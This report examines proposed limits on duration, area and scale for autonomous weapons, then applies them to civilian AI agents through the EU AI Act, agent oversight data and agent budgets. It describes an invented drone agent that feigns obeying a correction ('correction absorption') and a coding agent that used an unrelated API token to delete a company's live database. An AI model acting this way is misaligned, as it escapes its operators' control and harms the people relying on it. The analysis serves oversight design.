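| Experts' draft, December 2025 | Restrict it, no figure | Restrict it, and define a perimeter | Restrict the number of engagements | None yet; could become a protocol |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | No limit | No limit | No limit | Political pledge |
| US Directive 3000.09, 2023 | As the commander intends | As the commander intends | No limit on the number of strikes | Department policy |

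A government could comply with the Political Declaration and still let a drone find and strike targets across a province for a week, if it had tested the drone, defined its use and could switch it off. That mission would be harder to defend under the December draft, because the government would have to explain how the people in charge could anticipate a week of strikes.

A protocol would not automatically make the limits compulsory. If its drafters kept the word "should", a state could join and still set no time limit. For an outsider to identify a violation easily, the drafters would have to replace "should" and probably add figures for at least some uses, as the CCW's members did for anti-personnel mines in 1996.

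### The Review Conference of November 2026

The experts recommended that the CCW's Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November, endorse their text and decide by consensus how the work should continue. A United Nations transcript of a preparatory meeting in September shows that the disagreement was already clear by then.

Austria wanted a mandate to negotiate a protocol. It complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes to the experts' text at the last minute, and argued that "another deliberative mandate will not solve any outstanding issues". The ICRC and the UN Secretary-General had also called for treaty negotiations. The UN General Assembly had asked the CCW's members to finish the text "with a view to future negotiations".

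Russia said that existing law fully applies to these weapons and that it saw no convincing case for additional restrictions. It said that autonomy could reduce the harm weapons do, and that each state should choose its own forms and methods of human control. On that view, each state would decide what limits, if any, to set on duration, area and scale. Russia also insisted that states discuss the subject only in the CCW, where it can block a decision. China took a less definite position. It supported developing rules for new technologies within the CCW and asked for a mandate that everyone could accept.

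The United States proposed a five-year path towards a non-binding agreement, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026). According to the blog Bot Mutiny, The Guardian attributed the failure to agree on treaty talks to Russian objections.

The compromise gives the experts until 2028 to keep drafting rules. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report, says the conference could not agree to start negotiating a new protocol and left the experts to recommend whether the text should be legally binding. It dates the decision to 20 November, the last scheduled day, but The Science Diplomat gives 21 November.

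This is an advance on discussion alone, because the experts now have to produce rules. But they work by consensus, so a government that opposes a treaty can block a recommendation for one in 2028, much as it could in 2026. The decision does not settle whether the limits on duration, area and scale will be duties or advice, or whether they will ever include numbers.

The states that want a treaty could write one outside the CCW, as others did for anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. More than 70 governments would be a respectable start. But Russia and the United States would probably stay out, and the treaty would then bind few of the armies most likely to use the weapons.

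### Why radio jamming favours autonomy

Armies had already begun to use the weapons the experts were writing about. The best-known early case is from Libya. A UN panel reported in 2021 that forces allied with the government had hunted retreating convoys in 2020 with armed drones and loitering munitions, including the Turkish Kargu-2. The panel said users had programmed these munitions to attack without a data link to an operator. It did not establish that a Kargu-2 had chosen and killed anyone by itself, and the manufacturer said an operator must approve each attack.

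In Ukraine, the pressure to make weapons more autonomous comes largely from electronic warfare. A pilot normally steers a small attack drone by video, so the drone has to send pictures back and receive commands. Jammers drown out those signals with noise. The link is often worst just before impact, when the drone flies low, hills and buildings block the signal, and a jammer beside the target is closest. In 2023 Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month and that Russia had a major jamming system roughly every 10 kilometres along the front.

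One remedy is to let the drone finish the attack. The pilot finds a vehicle and marks it on the screen, and software keeps the camera on it if the link fails. Kateryna Bondar wrote in a 2025 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that this kind of autonomous navigation raises the share of successful attacks from 10–20% to about 70–80%. An army would then need an average of fewer than two drones per hit instead of five to ten.

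Such a drone is not an autonomous weapon, because a person picked the target. But the remedy works only if the pilot can see the target before the link fails. Further behind the front, jamming may cut off the drone before the pilot has found a target. The army can then give up the mission or let the drone find and choose a target itself. The second option may need little more than new software, because the drone already carries a camera and a processor that can follow a vehicle.

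There is some evidence that both Russia and Ukraine have used drones that select and attack targets without human intervention. In 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker told New Scientist that its drones had carried out attacks without human oversight on a small scale. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service reported that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets with onboard AI. Both sources had reason to exaggerate, Saker about its own product and the intelligence service about its enemy. By September 2026, though, AFP stated as fact that countries were developing and using weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention.

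The record from Gaza mostly concerns software that helps people choose targets, rather than autonomous weapons. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that the army had used software called Lavender to list suspected militants, and quoted an officer who spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike. The army described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence. Under either description, a person ordered each attack, so the limits drafted in Geneva would not apply, even if that person gave the order little thought.

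Armies can counter jamming without making drones autonomous. Since 2024 both Russia and Ukraine have used many drones that trail a thin glass fibre. The pilot steers through the fibre, which radio jammers cannot interfere with. The fibre can snag or break, and the drone can fly no further than the spool allows. The short range is a drawback for the army, but it also limits the area where the drone can operate, and nobody can remove that limit by editing software.

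Small attack drones have other built-in limits. A battery typically lasts tens of minutes, and most of the drones carry one warhead, which destroys the drone when it detonates. Each drone would therefore satisfy almost any plausible limit on duration or on the number of engagements. The danger comes from how many an army launches, so a limit on each weapon would achieve little compared with a limit on each operation.

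### Applying the limits to one night's mission

UNIDIR (2026) prepared a field manual to help states think through such cases. Its realistic scenarios are set in the air, on land and at sea, in wars between states and in civil wars, and each comes with questions about legal compliance. According to UNODA, UNIDIR ran breakfast workshops on the scenarios on four days of the final session. The following invented case is a similar exercise, and it shows what the limits would require of a commander.

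A brigade wants to destroy three mobile rocket launchers that move at night through a strip of farmland. A village lies 2 kilometres beyond the strip. The enemy is jamming both radio and satellite navigation. The brigade has twelve drones, each with one warhead and 40 minutes of battery. The strip is ten minutes' flight away.

The commander first restricts the target profile to tracked rocket launchers, which excludes the farmers' lorries. The December draft would have called for restricting it to military objects. The July draft had dropped the version the ICRC wanted, so the commander now relies mainly on the general law and good sense.

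The next limit is on the number of engagements. The commander wants at most four strikes in total. A limit of one strike per drone changes nothing, because each drone can strike only once. The drones cannot count one another's strikes while the enemy is jamming their radios, so the only reliable way to enforce the total is to launch four drones and keep eight on the ground.

The area limit is harder because, without satellite navigation, a drone has to estimate its position from its own movements and what its camera sees, and small errors accumulate. If the error can grow by 50 metres a minute, it could reach 2 kilometres after 40 minutes, so a drone could be over the village while its software still placed it inside the strip. After 20 minutes the error would be at most 1 kilometre, leaving a margin of 1 kilometre.

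The commander therefore sets a limit of 20 minutes from launch, which leaves about ten minutes for searching. In this case the time limit also enforces the area limit. Radio interference doesn't stop a clock inside the drone, so duration is probably the most dependable of the three limits under jamming.

Nobody can recall the drones, so they have to make themselves harmless when the time runs out, preferably over open fields. If they have found nothing by then, they must not extend the search. These settings would meet 7C and 7D.

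The draft directs the commander's attention to the right things, but a treaty could hardly have set the 20-minute limit, which depends on the drones' drift and the distance to the village. A less careful commander might allow the full 40 minutes and still claim to have limited the duration. The better test is whether that commander could anticipate the effects. Under that test, anyone who knew the drift figure would find 40 minutes hard to defend.

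### Checking a limit that exists only in software

Suppose one of the drones hits a house in the village, and the brigade says it had set a 20-minute limit. An inspector cannot tell from the outside of the remaining drones whether this is true. Drones with and without the limit have the same airframe, camera, processor and battery, and may differ only in one number in a settings file.

Reading the software would help only a little. The inspector would have to establish that that particular drone was running the code on display, and that nobody had changed it before launch or would do so after the inspection. An army could load a compliant version for the visit and replace it within minutes. Mines were easier to check in this respect, because their batteries run down regardless of what the army wants.

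Observers also cannot tell what limits a weapon has by watching it in use. A drone that circles for three hours may have no time limit, or an operator may have renewed its authorisation every 20 minutes.

Governments have shown little support for intrusive checks. In its September statement, Türkiye said that nobody should read the experts' report as requiring states to share source code or training data. The December draft left investigations to each state's internal mechanisms and made exchanges about legal reviews voluntary. When presenting the September revision, the chair said that one of the later paragraphs now contained only the essence and did not interfere in states' internal matters.

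In 2013, the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested a way round some of this in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, a paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. They wanted a state to be able to prove that a human had ordered an attack without revealing its military secrets to everyone else. The state would record what the operator saw, what command the operator gave and when. Software would compute a cryptographic hash of the record, a short code that works like a fingerprint. The state would keep the record and give only the code to a treaty organisation.

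The code reveals nothing useful about the attack, but changing even one character of the record would produce a different code. After a suspicious strike, the organisation could ask for the record, compute the code again and compare it with the one the state deposited. If the codes match, the state has not altered the record since the deposit.

The same method could cover operating limits. The record would need to include the activation time, authorised area, expiry time, permitted number of strikes, and the time and place of each strike. An investigator could then check whether the drone that hit the house had a 20-minute limit and whether it struck within it.

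A matching code shows that the record is unchanged, but not that it was true in the first place. An army could feed false times into the recorder, or write a false record shortly after the attack and deposit that record's code. Prompt deposits and tamper-resistant hardware would make this harder, but jamming delays deposits, and the army that might want to cheat has the hardware in its possession.

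A further weakness is that attacks can go unrecorded. If one recorded mission in a hundred broke its time limit, inspectors who examined 100 records at random would have about a 63% chance of finding at least one violation, and about a 95% chance with 300 records. Both figures assume that the army records its violations as faithfully as its lawful missions. An army that keeps one set of drones with recorders and another without will pass every inspection of the first set, unless somebody finds a drone from the second and can prove whose it was.

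When an attack drone explodes, it also usually destroys any recorder on board, and a jammed drone cannot transmit its data beforehand. That leaves the records made at the launch site. They could show that the crew set a 20-minute limit, which is useful because a commander has to answer for that decision, but they could not show that the drone kept to it.

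## 2017 to 2026: human control in rules for civilian AI

In 2013 Christof Heyns, a lawyer and UN special rapporteur, urged governments to hold off on autonomous weapons until they agreed how to deal with them. *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* (Heyns, 2017) argued that "meaningful human control", a phrase that also dates from that year of 2013, should be a guiding principle for all uses of AI. Civilian researchers and legislators have since taken up the principle in several forms, but they seem to have adopted the limits on duration, area and scale less often.

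### Weapons as a test case

Heyns observed that software already influenced who gets credit, how much tax people pay and who receives benefits. He saw weapons as the test case for decisions by computers in general, because if societies let machines decide whom to kill, it would be hard to explain why machines should not make almost any other decision.

The argument against fully autonomous weapons was that whoever programs or activates one decides in advance to kill, without knowing the circumstances. This objection applied even if the weapon made no mistakes. Heyns compared the decision to a mandatory death penalty, where legislators fix the sentence before any judge has heard the case.

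Heyns could accept a weapon that enters a building and kills one enemy commander whom a person has identified, partly because the space is confined and the weapon strikes soon after launch. The conclusion about AI in general suggests no comparable limits, such as how long a bank's lending software should run before someone reviews it or how many loans it may refuse. Heyns worried more that people would gradually lose control of the technology as a whole as they adopted one convenient use after another. That concern calls for general rules rather than settings on a particular machine.

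Part of the argument is also weaker outside war. Heyns thought that death by algorithm violated human dignity, but he distinguished weapons from self-driving cars, which may kill people even though their designers try to prevent it. The dignity argument applies even less to an AI agent that cancels the wrong hotel booking. His argument about accountability applies better to civilian AI. He held that nobody can fairly answer for something they had no control over, and that principle covers bank transfers as well as missiles.

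### Where and when a driverless car may run

From 2017 to 2021, a project at TU Delft in the Netherlands applied the idea of meaningful human control to self-driving cars. The university's project description, *Meaningful Human Control over automated driving systems*, credits the debates over military robots for the concept. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, by Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues (2022), brought the project's results together. The researchers wanted to avoid "responsibility gaps", in which something bad happens and it is unclear who should have prevented it.

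The road traffic treaties of 1949 and 1968 treat control as one driver's ability to steer the vehicle. Santoni de Sio and colleagues instead applied the tracking and tracing conditions, under which designers and regulators can share control of a car without steering it. This makes sense for a car with no driver, but it spreads control over many people, and Heyns had warned that if everyone is responsible, in effect no one is. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) notes that the literature still lacks methods for directly evaluating whether the interaction between drivers and their cars supports meaningful human control.

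Car engineers already had a more concrete tool, the operational design domain. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) quotes the industry standard J3016, which defines this domain as the operating conditions under which a driving system "is specifically designed to function". These conditions can include restrictions on geography, weather and time of day. In the terms of the weapons debate, the domain limits the area and situation of use.

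California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) publishes these conditions for each company. One is Mercedes-Benz, whose Drive Pilot system drives the car on highways while a person stays behind the wheel to take over when prompted. When the DMV first approved the system, it set a maximum speed of 40 miles per hour and excluded city streets and construction zones.

| Company | Places | Time | Weather | Top speed |
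|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercedes-Benz | Freeways and highways in four regions, Interstate 5, and Interstate 15 towards Nevada | Daytime | No heavy fog, smoke or dust, and no snowstorms or flooded highways | 40 mph at first approval |
| WeRide | San Jose and Santa Clara | Daytime | Clear, cloudy or light rain | 50 mph |

Diplomats in Geneva have never agreed on figures like these for autonomous weapons. Regulators can set them for cars partly because a highway changes little from one day to the next and nobody is trying to deceive the cars' sensors.

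The car can also enforce the boundary. Rules proposed by California DMV (2025) would make manufacturers certify that their vehicles cannot drive autonomously outside the domain they have disclosed. California DMV's order adopting new regulations also requires companies to test most types of vehicle for 50,000 autonomous miles on public roads throughout the intended domain before deploying them. This test is modest, because a system that completed it without a crash could still, at 95% confidence, crash as often as about once every 17,000 miles, a distance many Americans drive in little more than a year.

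In June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body, adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers must show that the system drives at least as well as a competent human, keep monitoring it after sale, and fit a device that stores safety data (UN News, 2026). *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis of the draft by the law firm Sidley, adds that manufacturers must describe the system's operational design domain and show that they have validated it for its intended scope. The data storage device should survive most crashes, unlike the recorder on an attack drone.

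These rules contain few limits on duration or scale. A car may drive around San Jose from dawn to dusk if it stays within its domain, and the categories on California's list cover places, times and driving conditions but not the number of cars. If a thousand cars run the same faulty software, each can make the same mistake while staying within its domain.

Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, extended the operational design domain beyond cars. They proposed that any system in which people work with AI should have an explicit "moral operational design domain", covering what the system ought to do as well as what it can do. A hammer can injure someone, they point out, but people ought to use it on nails. One of their cases is software that scores job applicants' recorded interviews by facial expression, word choice and tone of voice. The software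 may work on any clear recording, but the employer still has to decide whether a facial expression is a fair reason to reject an applicant.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues draw their account of control from the weapons debate, but their version of area and situation limits for AI in general comes from car engineering. It is harder to enforce than a speed limit, because a car can measure its speed, while software has no sensor for fairness and people disagree about what is fair.

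### What writers on AI agents took from the weapons debate

*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) follows most directly from Heyns's proposal, which it cites in support of its call for "responsible human oversight". The paper distinguishes systems that pursue goals people set, systems that also adapt to changes around them, and systems that develop their own goals. It defines AI as fully autonomous if the AI develops its own goals and no human oversees it responsibly.

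This draws the line in a different place from the ICRC, which considers a weapon autonomous even if a person set its goal and target profile. Who chose a system's goal is a poor guide to how much harm the system can do while pursuing it. For example, an AI agent told to "keep my spending down" has a goal set by a person, but it could run for a year and close accounts its user needs. Adewumi and colleagues seem to recognise this problem, since they think even merely adaptive weapons could threaten humanity if nobody oversees them.

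Another approach sets the level of human control by the risk of the task. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, would let AI decide alone on routine matters such as data entry and basic customer support, propose decisions under human supervision for moderate risks such as content moderation, and only assist with surgery or weapons. This is practical, and it resembles the way OpenAI's dots can read a user's email freely but need approval for purchases. Its weakness is that it classifies tasks one at a time. A $20 refund is low-risk, but an agent that wrongly issues 10,000 of them gives away $200,000, even though each refund belongs in the lowest category. The ICRC's restriction on scale is meant to address that kind of accumulation.

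Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complain that much of the literature on losing control of AI never defines control. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they build on cybernetics and management theory. On their account, people stay in control under four conditions:

- They can set goals and change them.
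- They have a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening.
- They have enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, which Chin and colleagues call requisite variety.
- The parts of their system pursue compatible goals.

People lose control when any of these fails, even if no AI seizes power. Suppose a company hands its stock ordering to an agent and dismisses the only employee who knew the suppliers. If the agent starts ordering the wrong parts, the managers may notice and still be unable to fix it. Chin and colleagues consider time and space mainly as human shortcomings, such as too little time to react or too little reach. A limit on duration or area addresses the same problem by restricting the machine, so that its actions stay within the time and reach that people have.

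Two papers try to measure human control numerically. In *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026) score military cyber operations from 0 to 1 on how well people understand the system, can predict it, can override it, have time to intervene, and can audit it afterwards. They combine the scores in a weighted average, with 30% for the power to override, though they acknowledge that the weights are illustrative. An average can also hide a critical weakness. A weapon that nobody could abort would score 0.70 if it were perfect in every other respect, which is higher than the 0.66 they give Volt Typhoon, an operation that kept access to critical infrastructure in the United States for at least five years. They therefore also require each score to be checked separately.

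Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, avoids this by letting the worst of six scores determine the total. Sahoo writes about military agents built on large language models, and comes closest to the ICRC's idea of limits set before activation. Each action gets a score between 0 and 1 for how hard it is to undo. The agent adds up the scores as it works:

budget used = score of action 1 + score of action 2 + … + score of latest action

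When the total reaches a budget set by the commander, the agent must pause until a person authorises it again. This limits scale better than a simple count of actions would, because a hundred harmless searches can use less of the budget than one deleted file. To limit duration, the agent must also report its state to a person at fixed intervals. If nobody confirms a report, it may take only reversible actions until somebody does.

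Sahoo illustrates the scheme with an invented mission in which eight drones watch a river crossing and report every 15 minutes. Each drone has a budget of 5, and all eight share a budget of 25. The individual budgets alone would let the drones use 40 in total, but the shared budget means that if they act at the same rate, all of them must stop when each has used just over 3. The Geneva draft leaves open whether to count for each weapon or for the whole operation, and Sahoo's scheme does both.

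In the story, an enemy feeds the drones false data about a target. The commander tells them to ignore it, and one drone acknowledges the order but moves only 40% of its sensor time elsewhere. Sahoo calls this "correction absorption". This behavior is a good reason to enforce limits outside the agent, as Sahoo proposes, since an agent that can reinterpret an order may also reinterpret a limit in its instructions. But somebody has to score the actions in advance, which is hard because agents are useful largely for finding ways of doing things that nobody listed. Even an action that looks easy to score, such as sending an email, can be scored wrongly if the email contains a trade secret.

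Limits may not be enough if the agent also decides what people see. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, Davidovic (2026) considers agents that combine data from many sensors for commanders. In one example, a commander asks an agent to find out which of several trucks may be carrying a hostage. The agent chooses which cameras to consult and how to reconcile conflicting readings, then gives an answer with a probability. The commander still decides what to do, but relies on the agent's interpretation of the data. Davidovic concludes that some such uses in lethal operations are incompatible with context-appropriate human judgement and control, the standard in the Geneva drafts.

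Davidovic confines this conclusion to the battlefield, where mistakes kill people quickly, but the mechanism is more general. A manager who approves a payment because an agent's summary describes the invoice as genuine has much the same problem, and limiting the number of payments does not make the summary more accurate.

Few authors seem to apply the ICRC's limits to AI agents. Sahoo comes closest, but writes about military agents. Most authors borrow the demand that people understand a system, be able to intervene and remain accountable.

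### What Article 14 requires, and of whom

The European Union turned some of those demands into law with its AI Act of 2024. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk AI system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse it. They must stay aware of the tendency to trust a machine too much. They must also be able to bring the system to a halt in a safe state "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" (quoted in Nayak and colleagues).

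Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight measures to match a high-risk system's risks, autonomy and context of use. These measures could include a time limit or a cap on actions where the risk calls for one, but the article mentions neither. The Act's closest equivalent to an operational design domain is the system's "intended purpose", which includes the context and conditions of use that the provider specifies. Organisations that use a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions, so a provider could use those instructions to limit duration or scale.

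As adopted in 2024, the Act applied Article 14 from 2 August 2026 to a list of sensitive uses, including hiring, credit scoring and policing, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Under the original dates, providers of new systems for the listed uses have had to comply with Article 14 since August 2026, while under the later dates no company has to comply yet.

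Article 14 does not cover AI agents as a category, because the Act mostly classifies systems by purpose. An agent that screens job applications is high-risk, while one that compares television prices is not, even if both run on the same model. A company that gives a general-purpose agent a high-risk purpose can take on the provider's duties. The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025, cover documentation, copyright and, for the most powerful models, risk assessment and security. They do not require a stop button. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it does not apply to autonomous weapons.

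An ordinary shopping or coding agent therefore falls largely outside Article 14, however long it runs. This sensibly avoids regulating trivial tools, but it fits less well with agents that take on whatever their users ask for, because the same agent may compare televisions and later sort job applications.

### A stop button and a limit set in advance

Companies have started to write their own rules. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models that puts human control ahead of autonomy and finishing the task. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, a model must accept being shut down and must let a task fail rather than get around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

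In October Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued that companies should treat an advanced model like a powerful employee who might make mistakes or come under someone else's influence. An authorised person should always be able to stop it mid-task, The Next Web reported in *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*. Nadella's advice concerns the controls a company puts around the model. These are safer to rely on than the draft code's rules on how the model behaves when someone tries to stop it, because they can still work when the model's training has failed.

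Article 14, the draft code and Nadella's advice all give people the power to stop the system. A stop button works only if somebody is watching, understands what is going wrong and presses it in time. A limit set in advance, such as the 20 minutes or the 50 payments, stops the system even when nobody is watching, and a person has to act for it to continue.

The weapons proposals include both supervision and limits, partly because a supervisor may lose the radio link or have too little time to decide. Civilian agents rarely face jamming, but they can act faster than anyone can read. A limit does little if the agent looks for ways past it, so Microsoft's rule that a model should fail rather than get round the rules would help, though somebody still has to set the limit.

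### How people supervise coding agents

The best public figures on how people use their power to stop AI agents come from Anthropic, a company that sells such agents. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses millions of interactions with Anthropic's models, using software that protects users' privacy. Some of these interactions come from Claude Code, its coding agent, where Anthropic can follow a whole session. Others come from businesses that build their own agents on its models, where it can see only individual actions.

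Half of all turns in Claude Code last less than about 45 seconds, measured from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, before falling back somewhat. Because it rose smoothly rather than jumping when new models came out, Anthropic thinks the increase came partly from users growing more confident.

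| Measure in Claude Code | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent may act without any approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns the user interrupts | 5% | About 9% |

Claude Code asks users to approve each action unless they choose to waive approval. Experienced users waive it twice as often as less experienced users, and they also interrupt Claude Code more often. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary, and argues that good oversight does not require approval of every action.

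That interpretation is plausible but goes a little beyond the data. When Anthropic sorted the reasons users gave for interrupting, the most common was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). These are mostly reasons to interrupt when trying to get work done. They show that users were paying some attention, but not that they would catch a harmful action in time. People who keep using the tool for hundreds of sessions may also differ from those who give up.

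On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. These requests are useful, but they depend on the agent recognising its own uncertainty, so an agent that is confidently wrong will carry on without asking.

Anthropic also examined 998,481 actions by its business customers' agents. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have some safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. People appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Anthropic used Claude itself to make these classifications. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where people can often undo a mistake.

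Only 0.8% of the actions seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The risk from any single action is therefore low, but it adds up over a long run. If an agent acts every ten seconds and its user checks on it once an hour, a problem that starts at a random moment will go unnoticed for half an hour on average. In that time the agent will take 180 more actions, and at Anthropic's average rate, one or two of them would be irreversible.

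Users also supervise for long stretches. In a later study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026, Anthropic reported that the average user spent 20 hours a week with the tool. Few people can watch a screen closely for that long.

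## Duration, area and scale worked out for one AI agent

A fictional retailer buys a smaller competitor and combines the two customer databases. About 9,600 people now seem to have two records and to have paid twice for the same $20 delivery subscription. A manager tells an AI agent to merge the duplicate records and refund the extra payments. The agent takes five actions for each customer. It copies the orders from the newer record to the older one, moves the loyalty points, deletes the newer record, refunds $20 and emails the customer.

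### What the manager authorises in advance

The manager knows what the agent will look for but not which records it will merge. The agent treats two records as duplicates if the name and address match, much as a weapon strikes when its sensor readings match the target profile. The records of a father and son who share a name and address would also match. Merging them could show the son everything his father has bought, and one of them would get a refund for a subscription he was using.

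The ICRC argues that the person who activates a weapon can judge its strikes only beforehand, and only if there are few possible outcomes. The law of war doesn't require the manager to make such a judgment about the agent. But the retailer will have to explain the agent's mistakes to its customers, and the manager can hardly answer for kinds of action that nobody considered. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of research on agent permissions, describes the same gap between what people consider in advance and what an agent does. Users typically specify a goal and the agent chooses operations as it gathers information, so permission for one way of reaching the goal doesn't necessarily cover another.

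The manager can keep the outcomes few enough to assess by grouping them and working out the worst case for each group, without listing every merge. If the payment system blocks any refund above $20 and any refund that would take the total above $2,000, the retailer can lose at most $2,000 in mistaken refunds, whichever customers the agent picks. The harm from wrong merges is harder to bound, because a breach of privacy has no obvious maximum cost, but a cap on the number of records at least limits how many people can be affected.

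### The nearest civilian form of each limit

The weapons limits in the table come from the ICRC's proposals and the December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS, the CCW's group of experts.

| Limit on a weapon | Nearest form for an AI agent | For the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Time until a person must authorise the agent again | One hour |
| Area | Named accounts, systems and networks | The customer database, the refund function and one mailbox |
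| Number of engagements | Caps on actions, copies, recipients and money | 500 actions and $2,000 for all copies together, with refunds only to the card that paid |
| Type of target | Type of object the agent may act on | Pairs of records with the same name, address and date of birth |
| Absence of civilians | Test environment | Invented customers and a payment system that moves no money |
| Deactivation | Shutdown and expiring credentials | A stop command, and a login that lapses soon after the hour |

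Engineers already use or propose most of the civilian forms of these limits. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a specification for purchases by AI agents, lets users sign constraints in advance on what an agent may do in their absence. According to AP2's overview, these constraints can include a budget and the permitted means of payment. The specification recommends the shortest expiry time that still lets the agent finish its task. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) similarly recommends granting access to sensitive systems only when a task needs it and only until the task ends.

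*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for systems of many agents, shows how an agent's area could be limited. Its sample permission for a support worker names three allowed actions, one customer, one region and when the permission expires. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) describes restricting everything an agent might do as difficult, and restricting which resources it can reach as more tractable.

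*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) sets six ceilings at the start of a session, including one on irreversible effects and one on computing cost. Software outside the AI model enforces them. In tests, the scheme as a whole lowered the share of legitimate tasks the agent completed by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person could approve high-impact actions, and by 13.9 points when nobody could.

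The test environment is the weakest match in the table. A ship's gun on the open sea is away from civilians and can still shoot down real missiles, but an agent working on invented customers can't issue real refunds, so the manager can use the test system only to rehearse the job. Isolation also takes work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a sandbox, a closed-off space for an agent's tools, as safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure it for each new capability.

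Expiring credentials work like the battery in a scatterable mine, which runs down even if the self-destruct mechanism fails. If the agent does not receive the stop command, it may keep running, but the database and the payment system will refuse its new requests once its credentials expire.

### How much an agent can do in an hour

Let each copy of the agent take 600 actions an hour, of which 1 in 1,000 is harmful. The calculation has the same form as the one for a weapon's expected wrongful strikes:

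harmful actions expected = 600 × copies × hours × 0.001

| Limit | Actions | Harmful actions expected |
|---|---|---|
| One copy for eight hours | 4,800 | 4.8 |
| Ten copies for eight hours | 48,000 | 48 |
| Ten copies for one hour | 6,000 | 6 |
| Ten copies with 500 actions each | 5,000 | 5 |
| Ten copies with 500 actions between them | 500 | 0.5 |

Ten copies of an agent would probably do more harm in an hour than one copy does in a working day, so hours measure exposure only when the speed and number of copies are fixed. A small attack drone's hardware largely fixes its speed and how many warheads it carries, so a 20-minute limit has a fairly stable meaning. But the manager can start nine more copies of an agent in moments, and a software update that doubles the agent's speed also doubles what it can do in an hour.

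A shared cap on actions stays the same however fast the copies work. One copy would use up 500 actions in 50 minutes, and ten copies would use them up in five. Either way, the chance of at least one harmful action is about 39%. A time limit is still useful alongside the cap, because the manager's information gets older even when the agent is idle. An agent that has used only 40 actions by Friday should not still have a working login on Monday, because the retailer may have changed its refund rules by then.

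One database command can merge all 9,600 pairs of records, which would count as a single action if the cap were on commands. The retailer should instead cap the number of records changed and dollars refunded, or give more weight to actions that are harder to undo, as Sahoo's budget for military agents does.

It is hard to enforce a cap that several copies share. Zhou and Zhang give the example of an agent with permission to buy one item, which passes the task to two purchasing agents. Each obeys its own limit of one item, but together they buy two. Their remedy is a common record in which an agent reserves part of the allowance before it acts. Checking what is left and reserving it must happen in one indivisible step. Otherwise, if the refund agents have used 499 of their 500 actions, all ten copies could see that one remains and take it, for a total of 509. Nine extra actions matter little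 here, but the same error could let ten agents each make an expensive purchase that was meant to be made once.

Agents that hand work to sub-agents need a similar rule. In *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, a sub-agent's budget cannot exceed what its parent has left. This caps the total only if the parent's balance falls by the amount it hands over. Otherwise, a parent with 500 actions left could give 500 to each of ten sub-agents.

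### Software has no distance

A drone that leaves its permitted area takes time to fly anywhere else, which gives people a chance to notice, but an agent can move from a test system to a live one in a single request.

In late April 2026, an AI coding agent was doing a routine task at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for rental businesses. It was working in the company's staging environment, a practice copy of its system, when a login failed. According to the AI Incident Database, the agent searched the code and found an API token, a kind of password for software, in an unrelated file. Someone had created the token to manage web domains, but it also gave access to everything PocketOS kept with its hosting company, Railway. The agent used it to delete the live database.

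The deletion took nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The backups seemed to be gone too, but Railway later recovered the data, Abdelwahab reported for the company in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway's website already gave people 48 hours to undo such a deletion, but the agent used a different route, which had no delay. Railway has since added the same delay to that route.

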